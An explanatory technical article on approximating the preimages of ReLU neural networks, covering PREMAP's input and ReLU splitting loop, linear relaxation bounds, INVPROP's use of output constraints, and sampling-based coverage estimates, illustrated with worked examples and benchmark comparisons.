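# Input and ReLU splitting in neural network preimage approximation

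## What a preimage approximation is and why regions are split

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft or the pixels of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible action. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. For example, if a controller takes the action with the highest score, the preimage of the outputs in which action 1 scores highest is the set of all inputs for which the controller takes action 1. Preimage approximation means finding simple shapes that together provably contain the preimage or provably lie inside it.

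An inner approximation of the inputs that lead to a desired output gives an engineer a set of inputs that are certain to produce it. An outer approximation of the inputs that lead to a dangerous output rules out that output for every input outside the approximation. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) puts this second use first among the reasons to work backwards through a network.

### Definitions

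Take a network f, an input box C (a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate) and an output region O, which is a set of finitely many linear inequalities on the outputs. "Score 1 is at least as high as scores 2, 3 and 4" is such a region, made of the three inequalities y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0. The preimage of O within C is

{ x in C : f(x) in O }.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the restricted preimage because it is limited to inputs inside the box. PREMAP is also the name of the paper's framework, the main published one for preimage approximation.

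An under-approximation is a set proved to lie inside the preimage, and an over-approximation is a set proved to contain all of it. The proof covers every point, not only those sampled. An under-approximation may therefore leave out inputs that satisfy the output condition, but it includes none that violate it. An over-approximation includes every input that satisfies the condition, but may also include some that violate it.

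Both are normally polytopes. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a box or a triangle. One polytope is rarely enough, so the usual output is a disjoint union of polytopes, meaning that no two overlap. Disjointness is useful because the volume of the union is then the sum of the polytopes' volumes.

The coverage ratio measures the quality of an approximation. It is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. The ratio is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation, and 1 is perfect in both cases. Users normally state the precision they want as a target for this ratio. For example, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) defines the under-approximation problem as finding disjoint polytopes inside the preimage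 whose total volume is at least c times the preimage's, for a given number c between 0 and 1. The true preimage's volume is unknown, so in practice programs estimate it by sampling.

### How the task differs from verification

Most work on neural network verification checks whether f(x) lies in O for every input x in the box C. A single bad input violates this property, so a verifier concentrates on the worst input in the box and tries to bound the output there. The property holds exactly when the preimage of O fills the box. If the property fails, verification doesn't show whether it fails on a small part of the box or on nearly all of it.

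In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret (2020) distinguish four related tasks. Verification gives a yes-or-no answer. Reachability analysis finds the set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. Inversion finds the inputs that produce a single output value, while preimage computation finds all the inputs whose outputs fall in a given region. One preimage can answer many separate verification questions.

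Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, the winner of a verification competition, on problems from that competition. One problem involved a controller for Cartpole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. For a wide range of angular velocities, α,β-CROWN returned "no" after 6.9 seconds. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to produce two polytopes on which the controller is guaranteed to take the specified action, and these covered 94.9 percent of the preimage. On a classifier for images of handwritten digits, with every pixel allowed to vary by 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3.0 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered the whole input box, according to sampling estimates. This does not prove that every image in the box is classified correctly, because the samples could have missed a small gap containing a misclassified image. But it does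 guarantee the classification of every point inside the two polytopes, while the verifier's "unknown" gives no guarantee for any point.

An under-approximation also supports claims about proportions, such as "the controller brakes in at least 90 percent of this box". Its volume is a lower bound on the volume of the preimage, so the claim holds if the under-approximation fills at least 90 percent of the box. An over-approximation cannot support that claim, because some of its volume may lie outside the preimage.

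The change of goal also affects the algorithm, because a split that is excellent for raising a verifier's bound at the worst point can be useless for a preimage solver, which aims to capture more volume, wherever that volume lies.

### ReLU neurons and a two-neuron example

The networks alternate linear layers with ReLU neurons. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each. Each result z, called a pre-activation, enters a ReLU neuron, which returns ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, the neuron is active and returns z; when z is negative, it is inactive and returns 0. Both behaviours are linear, so a ReLU network is difficult to analyse only because its neurons switch between them.

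Many neurons never switch between active and inactive over a limited set of inputs. Suppose a program has established that a neuron's pre-activation stays between l and u throughout a region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active there, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the program can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is classified as unstable. Loose bounds can cause a neuron to be classified this way even though its true pre-activation never changes sign.

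A small network from Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, shows all of this with two neurons:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), with x and y both between 0 and 1.

The first neuron receives x, which is never negative on the unit square, so it is stable and passes x on. The second receives y − x, which ranges from −1 to 1, so it is the only unstable neuron. The output is x + (y − x) = y where y ≥ x and x + 0 = x where y < x, so the network computes max(x, y).

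Let the output region be f ≤ 1/2. The larger of two numbers is at most 1/2 exactly when both are, so the preimage is the square [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2], of area 1/4. The smaller square [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.4] is an under-approximation with coverage 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. The triangle x + y ≤ 1 contains the whole preimage and has area 1/2, so it is an over-approximation with coverage 2. A verifier checking whether f ≤ 1/2 holds on the entire unit square would return "no", possibly with the counterexample (1, 0), but this result would not show that the condition holds on a quarter of the square.

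### The exact preimage and its price

An activation pattern records whether each neuron in the network is active or inactive. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU acts as a fixed linear function, so the whole network is linear up to an added constant. Gokavarapu (2025) proves this in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, and also proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a region with flat sides. Inside such a region, the condition "f(x) lies in O" is a list of linear inequalities on x, so each pattern contributes at most one polytope to the preimage. The union of these polytopes over all patterns is the exact preimage.

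In the max(x, y) example, two patterns occur. When the second neuron is active, f = y and the piece is the triangle x ≤ y ≤ 1/2. When it is inactive, f = x and the piece is the triangle y < x ≤ 1/2. Each triangle has area 1/8. The exact construction returns two triangles for a single square because it needs a piece for each pattern, even where the border between patterns is not part of the preimage's border.

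Matoba and Fleuret build the exact preimage by working backwards from the output. If a linear layer computes Wx + a and its output must satisfy b − A(Wx + a) ≥ 0, then its input must satisfy (b − Aa) − AWx ≥ 0, so one polytope turns into one polytope. The number of polytopes grows at a ReLU layer with n neurons, because there are 2ⁿ ways to assign "active" or "inactive" to the neurons, and the method writes down the polytope of values consistent with each assignment. It must then carry each of these polytopes back through the earlier layers.

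Most assignments are empty. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) calls a pattern "realizable" if it holds on a region of full dimension, and in practice these patterns are few compared with 2ⁿ. The worst case is still hard. Marzari and colleagues recall from earlier work that listing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and that the number of splits can grow exponentially whether one splits on inputs or on neurons.

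To measure how much computation this takes, Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method on two small tasks. In the first, a network with two inputs and 20 ReLU neurons assigns a point on a map to one of four parking lots. (An appendix to the paper describes one hidden layer of 20 neurons, but the paper's running example has two layers of 10.) The second is VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of nine networks with 21 hidden neurons each. They then ran PREMAP on the same tasks, with a target coverage of 0.90 for the inner approximation and 1.10 for the outer one. The table gives averages.

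| Task | Exact method | PREMAP, under-approximation | PREMAP, over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 20 neurons | 3,175 s, 13 polytopes | 1.1 s, 4 polytopes, coverage 0.945 | 1.1 s, 4 polytopes, coverage 1.081 |
| VCAS, 21 neurons | 6,363 s, 131 polytopes | 10.8 s, 15 polytopes, coverage 0.908 | 1.0 s, 1 polytope, coverage 1.041 |

The exact time for VCAS is 2.004 times the time for parking, and one additional neuron doubles the number of possible patterns, from 1,048,576 to 2,097,152. Both runs work out at about 330 patterns per second. On the parking task, the time also barely depended on which of the four lots was the target (3,111 to 3,207 seconds), although the number of polytopes in the answer varied from 7 to 20. These times fit a program that goes through every pattern, including those that contain no input. If the parking network has a single hidden layer, its 20 neurons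 define 20 straight lines, which cut the plane into at most 211 pieces. At most 211 patterns would then contain any input, and nearly all of the fifty-odd minutes would have gone on the others.

So the measured times depend partly on the implementation, and better enumeration algorithms can handle larger networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a parallel algorithm that can find all the linear pieces of networks with thousands of neurons, but notes that most modern networks have at least ten times as many. Better enumeration also doesn't shorten the answer, which still has a piece for every occupied pattern that meets the preimage.

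Anyone free to choose the model can avoid this problem. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) train a predictor whose preimages are, by construction, finite unions of ellipsoids. This does not help someone who has to examine an existing ReLU network.

### Why splitting helps, and the loop that does it

The alternative to enumeration is linear relaxation. A program bounds each unstable ReLU below and above by linear functions, then combines these into linear functions of the input that bound the whole network across the region. These bounds give a single polytope that is guaranteed to lie inside the preimage, or one that is guaranteed to contain it. This takes little computation, but a single polytope is usually a poor approximation. First, each unstable neuron adds error, which builds up from layer to layer. Second, a polytope is convex, meaning that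 it contains the straight line between any two of its points, whereas the preimage may have dents or consist of several disconnected parts, which a single polytope cannot match however tight the bounds are.

Splitting the region improves the approximation in two ways. In a smaller region the pre-activations vary less, so some unstable neurons become stable and the relaxation of the others gets tighter. Several convex pieces can also follow a nonconvex shape that a single piece cannot. However, every split replaces one region with two, and the solver has to compute new bounds for both. Halving a d-dimensional box along every coordinate produces 2ᵈ boxes, so the solver has to be selective about where it splits.

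PREMAP organises the work as a loop:

1. Bound the current region, starting with the whole input box, and derive one polytope from the bounds.
2. Estimate by sampling how far the polytope's volume is from that of the true preimage in the region.
3. Pick the region where this gap is largest.
4. Split it in two.
5. Bound both parts, put them back in the queue, and repeat until the total volume reaches the target or the number of iterations reaches its limit.

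The splits form a tree whose leaves are the current regions. Each region is a box together with the signs of any neurons that earlier splits have fixed. The regions do not overlap and together they fill the original box, so the union of their polytopes approximates the whole preimage. Because each polytope is sound for its own region, a user can stop the loop at any time and keep a valid result, as Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) stress in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, which describes PREMAP and their faster successor to it, PREMAP2. Stopping early only reduces how much of the preimage the polytopes cover.

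*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced the loop for under-approximations only. The 2025 version also handles over-approximations, but each run produces only one of the two types. Both versions offer two ways of splitting in step 4.

An input split cuts the region along one input coordinate, at the midpoint of its range. Both parts of a box are again boxes, so the geometry stays simple, and one cut can narrow the range of many neurons at once. However, it does not guarantee that any particular neuron becomes stable. In the max(x, y) example, a cut at x = 1/2 leaves y − x between −1/2 and 1 on the left and between −1 and 1/2 on the right, so the neuron is unstable on both sides. The cut does isolate the preimage, which lies entirely in the left half. With many inputs, choosing the coordinate is also difficult, and Björklund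 and colleagues report that input splitting scales poorly beyond low-dimensional data, which rules it out for most work on images.

A ReLU split instead divides the region by the sign of one unstable neuron's pre-activation z, with inputs where z ≥ 0 in one part and inputs where z < 0 in the other. The neuron is then stable in both parts, so an exact linear function replaces its relaxation. In the example, splitting on y − x cuts the unit square along its diagonal. The network equals y on one side and x on the other, so no relaxation error remains. Real networks have many more unstable neurons, and a ReLU split is guaranteed to stabilize only the neuron it splits on. Also, for a neuron beyond the first layer, the set where z = 0 can bend inside the region, so the two parts may not be polytopes even though the output format requires them.

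A PREMAP user must choose either input or ReLU splitting before a run. The true-or-false setting SplitOnInput applies to every split in the tree, so PREMAP does not cut the input box at one node and fix a neuron at the next. Zhang and colleagues describe the strategies as alternatives for different applications, "but not both simultaneously". Albool and Shoukry score both kinds of split within one run, but for networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs.

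## Bounding one region with a single polytope

PREMAP's bounding step computes one polytope for one region. For simplicity, the region in this section is a box C in which no split has fixed any neuron's sign.

### From output constraints to half-spaces

Write the K inequalities that define the output region O as cᵢ·y + dᵢ ≥ 0. Zhang and colleagues append each one to the network as an extra linear layer. This gives K functions with one output each,

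gᵢ(x) = cᵢ·f(x) + dᵢ,

and an input x in C belongs to the preimage exactly when gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i. On the parking task, K = 3 for each of the four lots.

Each gᵢ is still as complicated as the network itself. The solver therefore encloses it between two linear functions of the input:

Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every x in C.

The inputs where a linear function is at least zero form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat border (in two dimensions, a straight line). Intersecting the half-spaces with the box gives a polytope. The lower bounds produce the under-approximation and the upper bounds produce the over-approximation:

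under = { x in C : L₁(x) ≥ 0, …, L_K(x) ≥ 0 }

over = { x in C : U₁(x) ≥ 0, …, U_K(x) ≥ 0 }

If x lies in the first set, then gᵢ(x) ≥ Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x belongs to the preimage. If x belongs to the preimage, then Uᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x lies in the second set. Both arguments rely on bounds that hold only inside C, so the polytope must include the box's constraints.

Zhang and colleagues give some of these bounds for parking lot 1, whose preimage they describe as the unit square in one corner of a 2 × 2 map. For the constraint y₁ ≥ y₂, the lower bound is −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 and the upper bound is −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18. The true border is the line x₁ = 1. Along the side of the unit square, the border from the lower bound lies between x₁ = 0.72 and x₁ = 0.97, and the border from the upper bound lies between 1.16 and 1.24. The three upper bounds and the box enclose an area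 of about 1.39. Since the preimage has area 1, the over-approximation's coverage before any split is also about 1.39.

### Linear bounds for a ReLU network

The bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ come from linear relaxation. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z between l and u, the relaxation is

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph lies below this line because ReLU is convex. The lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α. It is valid for z ≥ 0 because αz ≤ z, and for z < 0 because αz ≤ 0. The upper line is fixed by l and u, but the solver can choose α separately for each unstable neuron. Stable neurons keep their exact linear functions.

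The solver combines these lines by working backwards from the output. Each g is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. For a lower bound on g, the solver replaces every ReLU output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every one that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of that layer's pre-activations. Those are weighted sums of ReLU outputs from the layer before, so the solver substitutes them and repeats the replacement, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on g, it swaps the two lines. PREMAP does this for all K constraints in parallel.

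The relaxation also needs l and u for every neuron. The solver can find them in the same way, by treating the neuron's pre-activation as the output and working back to the input. This gives a linear function to minimise or maximise over a box. For the minimum, the solver sets each coordinate to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if negative.

Loose values of l and u weaken everything that depends on them. At z = 0, the ReLU returns 0 but the upper line is at −ul/(u − l), an error of 1/2 for the interval [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2].

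### The bounds for max(x, y)

For the two-neuron network f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), the output region f ≤ 1/2 gives one constraint, g = 1/2 − f ≥ 0. On the unit square only the second neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its output lies between α(y − x) and (y − x + 1)/2. Adding the first neuron's output, x, gives

x + α(y − x) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2.

An upper bound on f is a lower bound on g, so it produces the under-approximation, which is the set where (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1/2, or x + y ≤ 0. The only point of the unit square in this set is the corner (0, 0), so the under-approximation has zero area and zero coverage, although the preimage fills a quarter of the square. The upper bound exceeds f by (1 − |x − y|)/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 along the diagonal x = y, and this diagonal runs through the middle of the preimage.

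The lower bound on f produces the over-approximation,

(1 − α)x + αy ≤ 1/2.

With α = 0 this is the left half of the square, with α = 1 it is the bottom half, and with α = 1/2 it is the triangle x + y ≤ 1. At the point (1/2, 1/2) the left-hand side equals 1/2 for every α, so the border always passes through the centre of the square. Every line through the centre cuts the square into two equal areas, so the over-approximation has area 1/2 and coverage 2 for every α.

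Tuning α cannot improve either result, because the under-approximation does not depend on α and the over-approximation has the same area for every α. PREMAP has to split the square to improve them. The left half and the bottom half are both valid over-approximations, and their intersection is exactly the preimage. But PREMAP doesn't find this intersection, because it keeps one half-space per output constraint and there is only one constraint here.

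### Choosing α to gain volume

α does matter for other output regions, such as f ≥ 3/4. The preimage of this region is the L-shaped set where at least one coordinate reaches 3/4, and its area is 7/16. The lower bound on f now gives the under-approximation, (1 − α)x + αy ≥ 3/4. This is a strip of area 1/4 when α = 0, with coverage 0.57, and a triangle of area 1/8 when α = 1/2, with coverage 0.29.

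A verifier's usual objective gives these two slopes the same score. The verifier chooses α to maximize the lower bound's minimum over the box, because it succeeds only when that minimum is at least zero. In this example the lower bound on g is (1 − α)x + αy − 3/4. Its minimum is −3/4 at the corner (0, 0) for every α, so the score is the same however much of the square the polytope covers.

PREMAP chooses α to increase volume instead. It draws N points x₁, …, x_N uniformly from the region, and the fraction that falls inside the polytope, multiplied by the region's volume, estimates the polytope's volume. A point lies inside when the smallest of L₁, …, L_K is at least zero there. This count can't guide gradient descent, because a small change in α usually moves no sampled point across the border, and then the count doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues therefore make two replacements:

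1. They replace the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0.
2. They replace the minimum of the Lᵢ with −log(e^(−L₁) + … + e^(−L_K)), a smooth function known as log-sum-exp with its signs changed. It is never above the true minimum and never more than log K below it.

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so each sampled point contributes

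1 / (1 + e^(−L₁(x)) + … + e^(−L_K(x))).

A point x contributes close to 1 when it satisfies all the constraints by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it violates one of them badly. A point just outside the polytope still contributes a gradient that shows how to move the border towards it. PREMAP maximises the sum over all the points by projected gradient descent, which moves any α outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end of the interval after each step. For an over-approximation, it minimises the same sum with Uᵢ in place of Lᵢ. After a ReLU split, the same optimisation can also tune multipliers that enforce the sign of the split neuron.

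Every α in the interval gives a valid bound, so an unlucky sample can make the polytope smaller than necessary but cannot make it unsound. The smooth objective only approximates volume, because points contribute more the farther they lie inside the polytope. In the f ≥ 3/4 example, the average contribution over the square is 0.439 for α = 0 and 0.438 for α = 1/2. This ranks the slopes correctly, but the difference is tiny compared with the twofold difference in area, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the narrow range of values that the bound takes here.

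### INVPROP and the output constraint

PREMAP derives the limits l and u of each neuron from the region alone. For an over-approximation, the output constraint can tighten these limits. The polytope has to contain the inputs that satisfy the constraint, so the limits need to hold only for those inputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm based on this idea.

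They illustrate it with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for a single input x between −2 and 2. The output region is the interval from 1 to 1.02. The first neuron's pre-activation is x itself, so the input box bounds it to [−2, 2]. The output is below 1 for negative x and equals 2x + 1 for x ≥ 0, so it falls in the output region only when x is between 0 and 0.01. On the preimage, the pre-activation therefore stays in [0, 0.01] and the neuron is stable.

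INVPROP has no such case analysis and uses a multiplier instead. Suppose the output constraint is h(x) ≤ 0, and the solver wants the smallest value that a linear function c·x takes on the preimage. It chooses a number γ ≥ 0 and finds a lower bound on

c·x + γh(x)

over the whole box. Inside the preimage γh(x) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most c·x there. Any lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on c·x over the preimage. The function h is the network with one more linear layer, so backward propagation works as before, and gradient ascent tunes γ along with the slopes α. Setting γ = 0 ignores the output constraint and recovers ordinary bound propagation. To tighten the limits of a hidden neuron, INVPROP puts the neuron's pre-activation z, or −z, in place of c·x.

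INVPROP works in rounds because better limits give a tighter relaxation, which gives better limits. In the one-input example, relaxing both neurons on their original intervals proves only that x is between −1.2 and 0.01. Relaxing them again on the new intervals raises the lower limit to −0.014, and a third round raises it to −0.004. On a larger control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds shrank the hidden-layer intervals by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

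INVPROP also builds its polytope differently from PREMAP. The user picks directions c, and INVPROP computes one half-space for each. Kotha and colleagues used 40 evenly spaced directions for problems with two inputs, and recommend a plain box (two directions per input) when there are many inputs. For max(x, y) with f ≤ 1/2, the box over-approximation is the exact preimage without any split, because each half-space can use its own α. For the linear function −x, setting γ = 1 and α = 0 gives the lower bound −x + (x − 1/2) = −1/2, so x ≤ 1/2. For −y, setting γ = 1 and α = 1 gives y ≤ 1/2.

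This does not carry over to under-approximations, because showing that a polytope contains no bad inputs requires bounds that hold for the inputs violating the constraint, which INVPROP's bounds do not cover. One workaround is to over-approximate the violating inputs separately for each output constraint and remove these over-approximations from the box. Whatever remains lies inside the preimage. In the max(x, y) example, however, the violating inputs include both (1, 0) and (0, 1), where y − x takes its extreme values −1 and 1. The neuron's limits therefore cannot shrink, and the relaxation rules out nothing. The under-approximation is still empty, so INVPROP needs a split here, as PREMAP does.

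The tighter limits take a lot of computation. In INVPROP the limits of each layer also depend on the layers after it, so the program sweeps from the last layer to the first and repeats until the result stops improving. Refining one layer takes a propagation through the network, so the computation for a sweep over all layers grows quadratically with depth. Kotha and colleagues therefore suggest refining only the layers near the output. For an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, they tightened only the last two intermediate layers. On 116 difficult robustness problems, α,β-CROWN alone verified 48 before the time limit. Adding INVPROP let it verify 6 more that had timed out and made it faster on nearly all the others it could solve.

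### What tighter bounds can and cannot replace

The output constraint can contribute a lot, as Kotha and colleagues' own tests show. In one test, they bounded the states of a simple two-variable control system that lead to a collision with an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP enclosed these states with coverage 1.46 in 17.9 seconds, without splitting the input. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method that did split it, took 42.9 seconds and produced a much looser enclosure, with coverage 4,021.

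Another of their tests separates the error of the relaxation from the error of using a single convex shape. The network has two inputs and decides whether a point resembles its training data, which form two clusters. The preimage of "resembles the training data" is not convex. Kotha and colleagues over-approximated it with 40 half-spaces in three ways:

| Method | Input split | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
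| Mixed-integer solver, which treats the ReLUs exactly | none | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | none | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP | four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The difference between 4.39 and 1.47 comes from the relaxation, since the exact solver removes it. The remaining excess of 0.47 comes mostly from the preimage's shape. Cutting the input box into four quadrants reduced both errors and gave a tighter result than the exact solver did on the whole box, in less than a hundredth of the time.

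Björklund and colleagues ran PREMAP2 on the same network and obtained an over-approximation with coverage 1.1 in 2.9 seconds on a CPU. They compared this with INVPROP's published time of 12.0 seconds on a GPU and did not rerun INVPROP, so the two times come from different machines.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two programs on the parking task, using input splitting in PREMAP. The original INVPROP produced better over-approximations, with an average coverage of 1.059 in 0.84 seconds against PREMAP's 1.081 in 1.15 seconds. They attribute this to INVPROP's tighter intermediate limits, which reduce the number of splits. For under-approximations, they adapted INVPROP by removing the violating inputs, as described above. PREMAP did better on these, with coverage of 0.945 in 1.12 seconds against INVPROP's 0.909 in 2.40 seconds.

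They then tested an updated INVPROP, which supports both kinds of approximation, on three larger controllers. The networks for Cartpole and Lunarlander, which lands a spacecraft, have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The network for Dubinsrejoin, which steers an aircraft back into formation behind a leader, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

| Controller | Approximation | INVPROP: coverage, polytopes, time | PREMAP: coverage, polytopes, time |
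|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | under | 0.760, 81, 19.8 s | 0.766, 25, 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | over | 1.119, 196, 224.7 s | 1.242, 8, 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander | under | 0.756, 256, 325.2 s | 0.759, 12, 8.1 s |
| Lunarlander | over | 1.378, 221, 358.4 s | 1.247, 90, 50.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | under | 0.441, 295, 360.7 s | 0.765, 20, 12.7 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | over | 1.876, 205, 361.2 s | 1.232, 13, 8.8 s |

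PREMAP was faster and used fewer polytopes in all six cases. On Dubinsrejoin it also covered far more of the preimage, even though INVPROP ran for about 30 to 40 times as long. INVPROP was tighter only on the Cartpole over-approximation. PREMAP's results on these controllers are all just past 0.75 or 1.25, the targets that Zhang and colleagues use in their other controller tests, which suggests that it stopped as soon as it reached the target. The 5.8 and 224.7 seconds for Cartpole are therefore times to reach different precisions, and the table doesn't show how long PREMAP would take to reach 1.119.

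Zhang and colleagues, who developed PREMAP, ran this comparison. It tests two complete programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their bounding steps. They attribute PREMAP's advantage to how it selects regions and chooses where to split them. If they are right, good splits gained more coverage per second on these shallow networks than tighter intermediate limits did. The comparison doesn't show how PREMAP would perform with INVPROP's limits, a combination they propose as future work.

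### Tightening only some of the limits

A preimage solver has to bound every new region, so any extra work in the bounding step is repeated after each split. Solvers therefore often don't update the intermediate limits. Björklund and colleagues note that β-CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind PREMAP, typically updates only the final layer after a split. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so optimising the limits of each one takes too much computation to be practical. The verifier it introduces instead reuses linear constraints that are already available to remove the parts of the region that they exclude. This takes little computation and tightens the limits throughout the network.

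*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) is a more direct successor to INVPROP. It extends INVPROP's theorem from ReLU to general activation functions and implements the result in the Marabou verifier. The method uses the extra computation on only two or three unstable neurons in one layer, computing linear bounds that involve several of them at once. These bounds can be tighter than any relaxation that treats each neuron separately. The method chooses the final slopes α by minimising the volume of a polytope in the input space, an idea taken from the 2023 version of PREMAP.

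Shmuel and Katz tested this on 344 robustness problems for handwritten-digit classifiers. Marabou solved 202 of them with ordinary single-neuron bounds, 301 with joint bounds for the selected neurons, and only 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons, because computing so many bounds used up the time. Ordinary bounds were fastest on many easy problems. The tests didn't measure coverage, so they don't show how much preimage volume the selected bounds would gain. Shmuel and Katz also apply the method only once, before the first split, because repeating it after every split would take too much computation. A preimage solver that adopted the method would have to do this computation for every new region.

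## Measuring coverage, choosing the next region and stopping

After bounding a region, a solver must measure how much of the preimage the new polytope covers, because this determines which region to split next and when to stop. Computing the exact volume of even a polytope takes specialised software and a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates the volumes of both the polytope and the preimage by sampling.

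### Choosing the region with the largest gap

PREMAP runs the network on N random points from the region. It counts the points whose outputs satisfy the output constraints and the points that lie in the polytope. For an under-approximation, the region's priority is the difference between the two estimated volumes:

priority = (volume of region / N) × (points in preimage − points in polytope).

The polytope lies inside the preimage and both counts use the same points, so the difference is the number of preimage points the polytope misses. For an over-approximation, PREMAP swaps the two counts, so the difference is the number of points the polytope wrongly includes. The loop always splits the region with the highest priority.

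In the max(x, y) example with f ≤ 1/2, the under-approximation of the whole square is empty, so its priority is about 1/4, the full area of the preimage. After the square is cut at x = 1/2, y − x lies between −1/2 and 1 in the left half, which gives the upper bound f ≤ (x + 2y + 1)/3. The polytope is the triangle x + 2y ≤ 1/2, with area 1/16, so the left half's priority is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. The right half meets the preimage only along part of its edge, so its priority is zero and PREMAP does no more computation on it.

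The priority measures missing volume, so a large region with 90 percent coverage can be split before a small region with none. This volume is what a perfect approximation would add, and the next split may add much less.

Zhang and colleagues tested the priority rule in the first version of PREMAP, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. On five tasks, the rule needed an average of 52 polytopes and 60 seconds, while choosing regions at random needed 246 polytopes and 243 seconds. These averages understate the difference, because on Dubinsrejoin random choice hit the iteration limit with 502 polytopes and 61.8 percent coverage, while the priority rule reached 75.1 percent with 83 polytopes. The rule adds little computation, since PREMAP already needs sampled points to tune the slopes α for volume.

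On Cartpole, the number of polytopes fell as the sample size grew, because better volume estimates led to better choices. The decline levelled off at about 10,000 samples, the number Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments.

### Stopping the loop

The user sets a target coverage r, and PREMAP multiplies it by the estimated volume of the preimage to get a target volume. An under-approximation run stops when the estimated volume of its polytopes rises to the target, and an over-approximation run stops when that volume falls to the target. Both kinds of run also stop at an iteration limit, which was 1,000 in the controller tests. Björklund and colleagues gave PREMAP2 a time limit of ten minutes instead.

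The result is also valid if a user stops the loop earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never reduces the total volume of an under-approximation, provided the program does not tune its bounds on random samples. PREMAP does tune them, so a split can occasionally lose volume, although the result remains sound. The bounds for the original region are still valid in both parts, so a program could use them wherever they cover more.

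Stopping too early can also return an under-approximation that is sound but contains no inputs. Björklund and colleagues certified a stop-sign image against a patch of sunlight, modelled as a triangle of pixels that could each take any brightness between the original value and white. PREMAP2 covered nothing at first, because the bounds were too loose to certify any part of the region. Coverage then rose, and the gains slowed as the regions became smaller.

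Stopping on an estimate also introduces a small bias. The program checks the estimated coverage repeatedly and stops the first time it passes the target, which is more likely to happen when the estimate is too high than when it is too low. A reported coverage of 0.750 for a target of 0.75 may therefore mean that the true coverage is slightly below the target. Estimating the coverage again on a fresh set of points after the loop has stopped removes this bias.

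### How accurate a coverage figure is

The linear bounds prove that each polytope is sound, without any sampling. But coverage is estimated from sampled points, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of points.

Suppose that n of the sampled points lie in the preimage and that the polytopes of an under-approximation contain a share p of them. The standard error of the estimated coverage is

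√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 2,000, the standard error is √(0.09/2,000) ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88.7 to 91.3 percent. With n = 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.3 percentage points. Only samples in the preimage count towards n, so if the preimage fills a tenth of the box, 2,000 samples from the box give an n of only about 200 and a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

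The formula fails when the polytopes contain every sampled point, because it then gives an error of zero. If the polytopes miss a share q of the preimage, the probability that none of n points falls in the missed part is (1 − q)ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent when q is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So when a sample has no misses, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the missed share is about 3/n, which is 0.15 percent for 2,000 points and 0.03 percent for 10,000.

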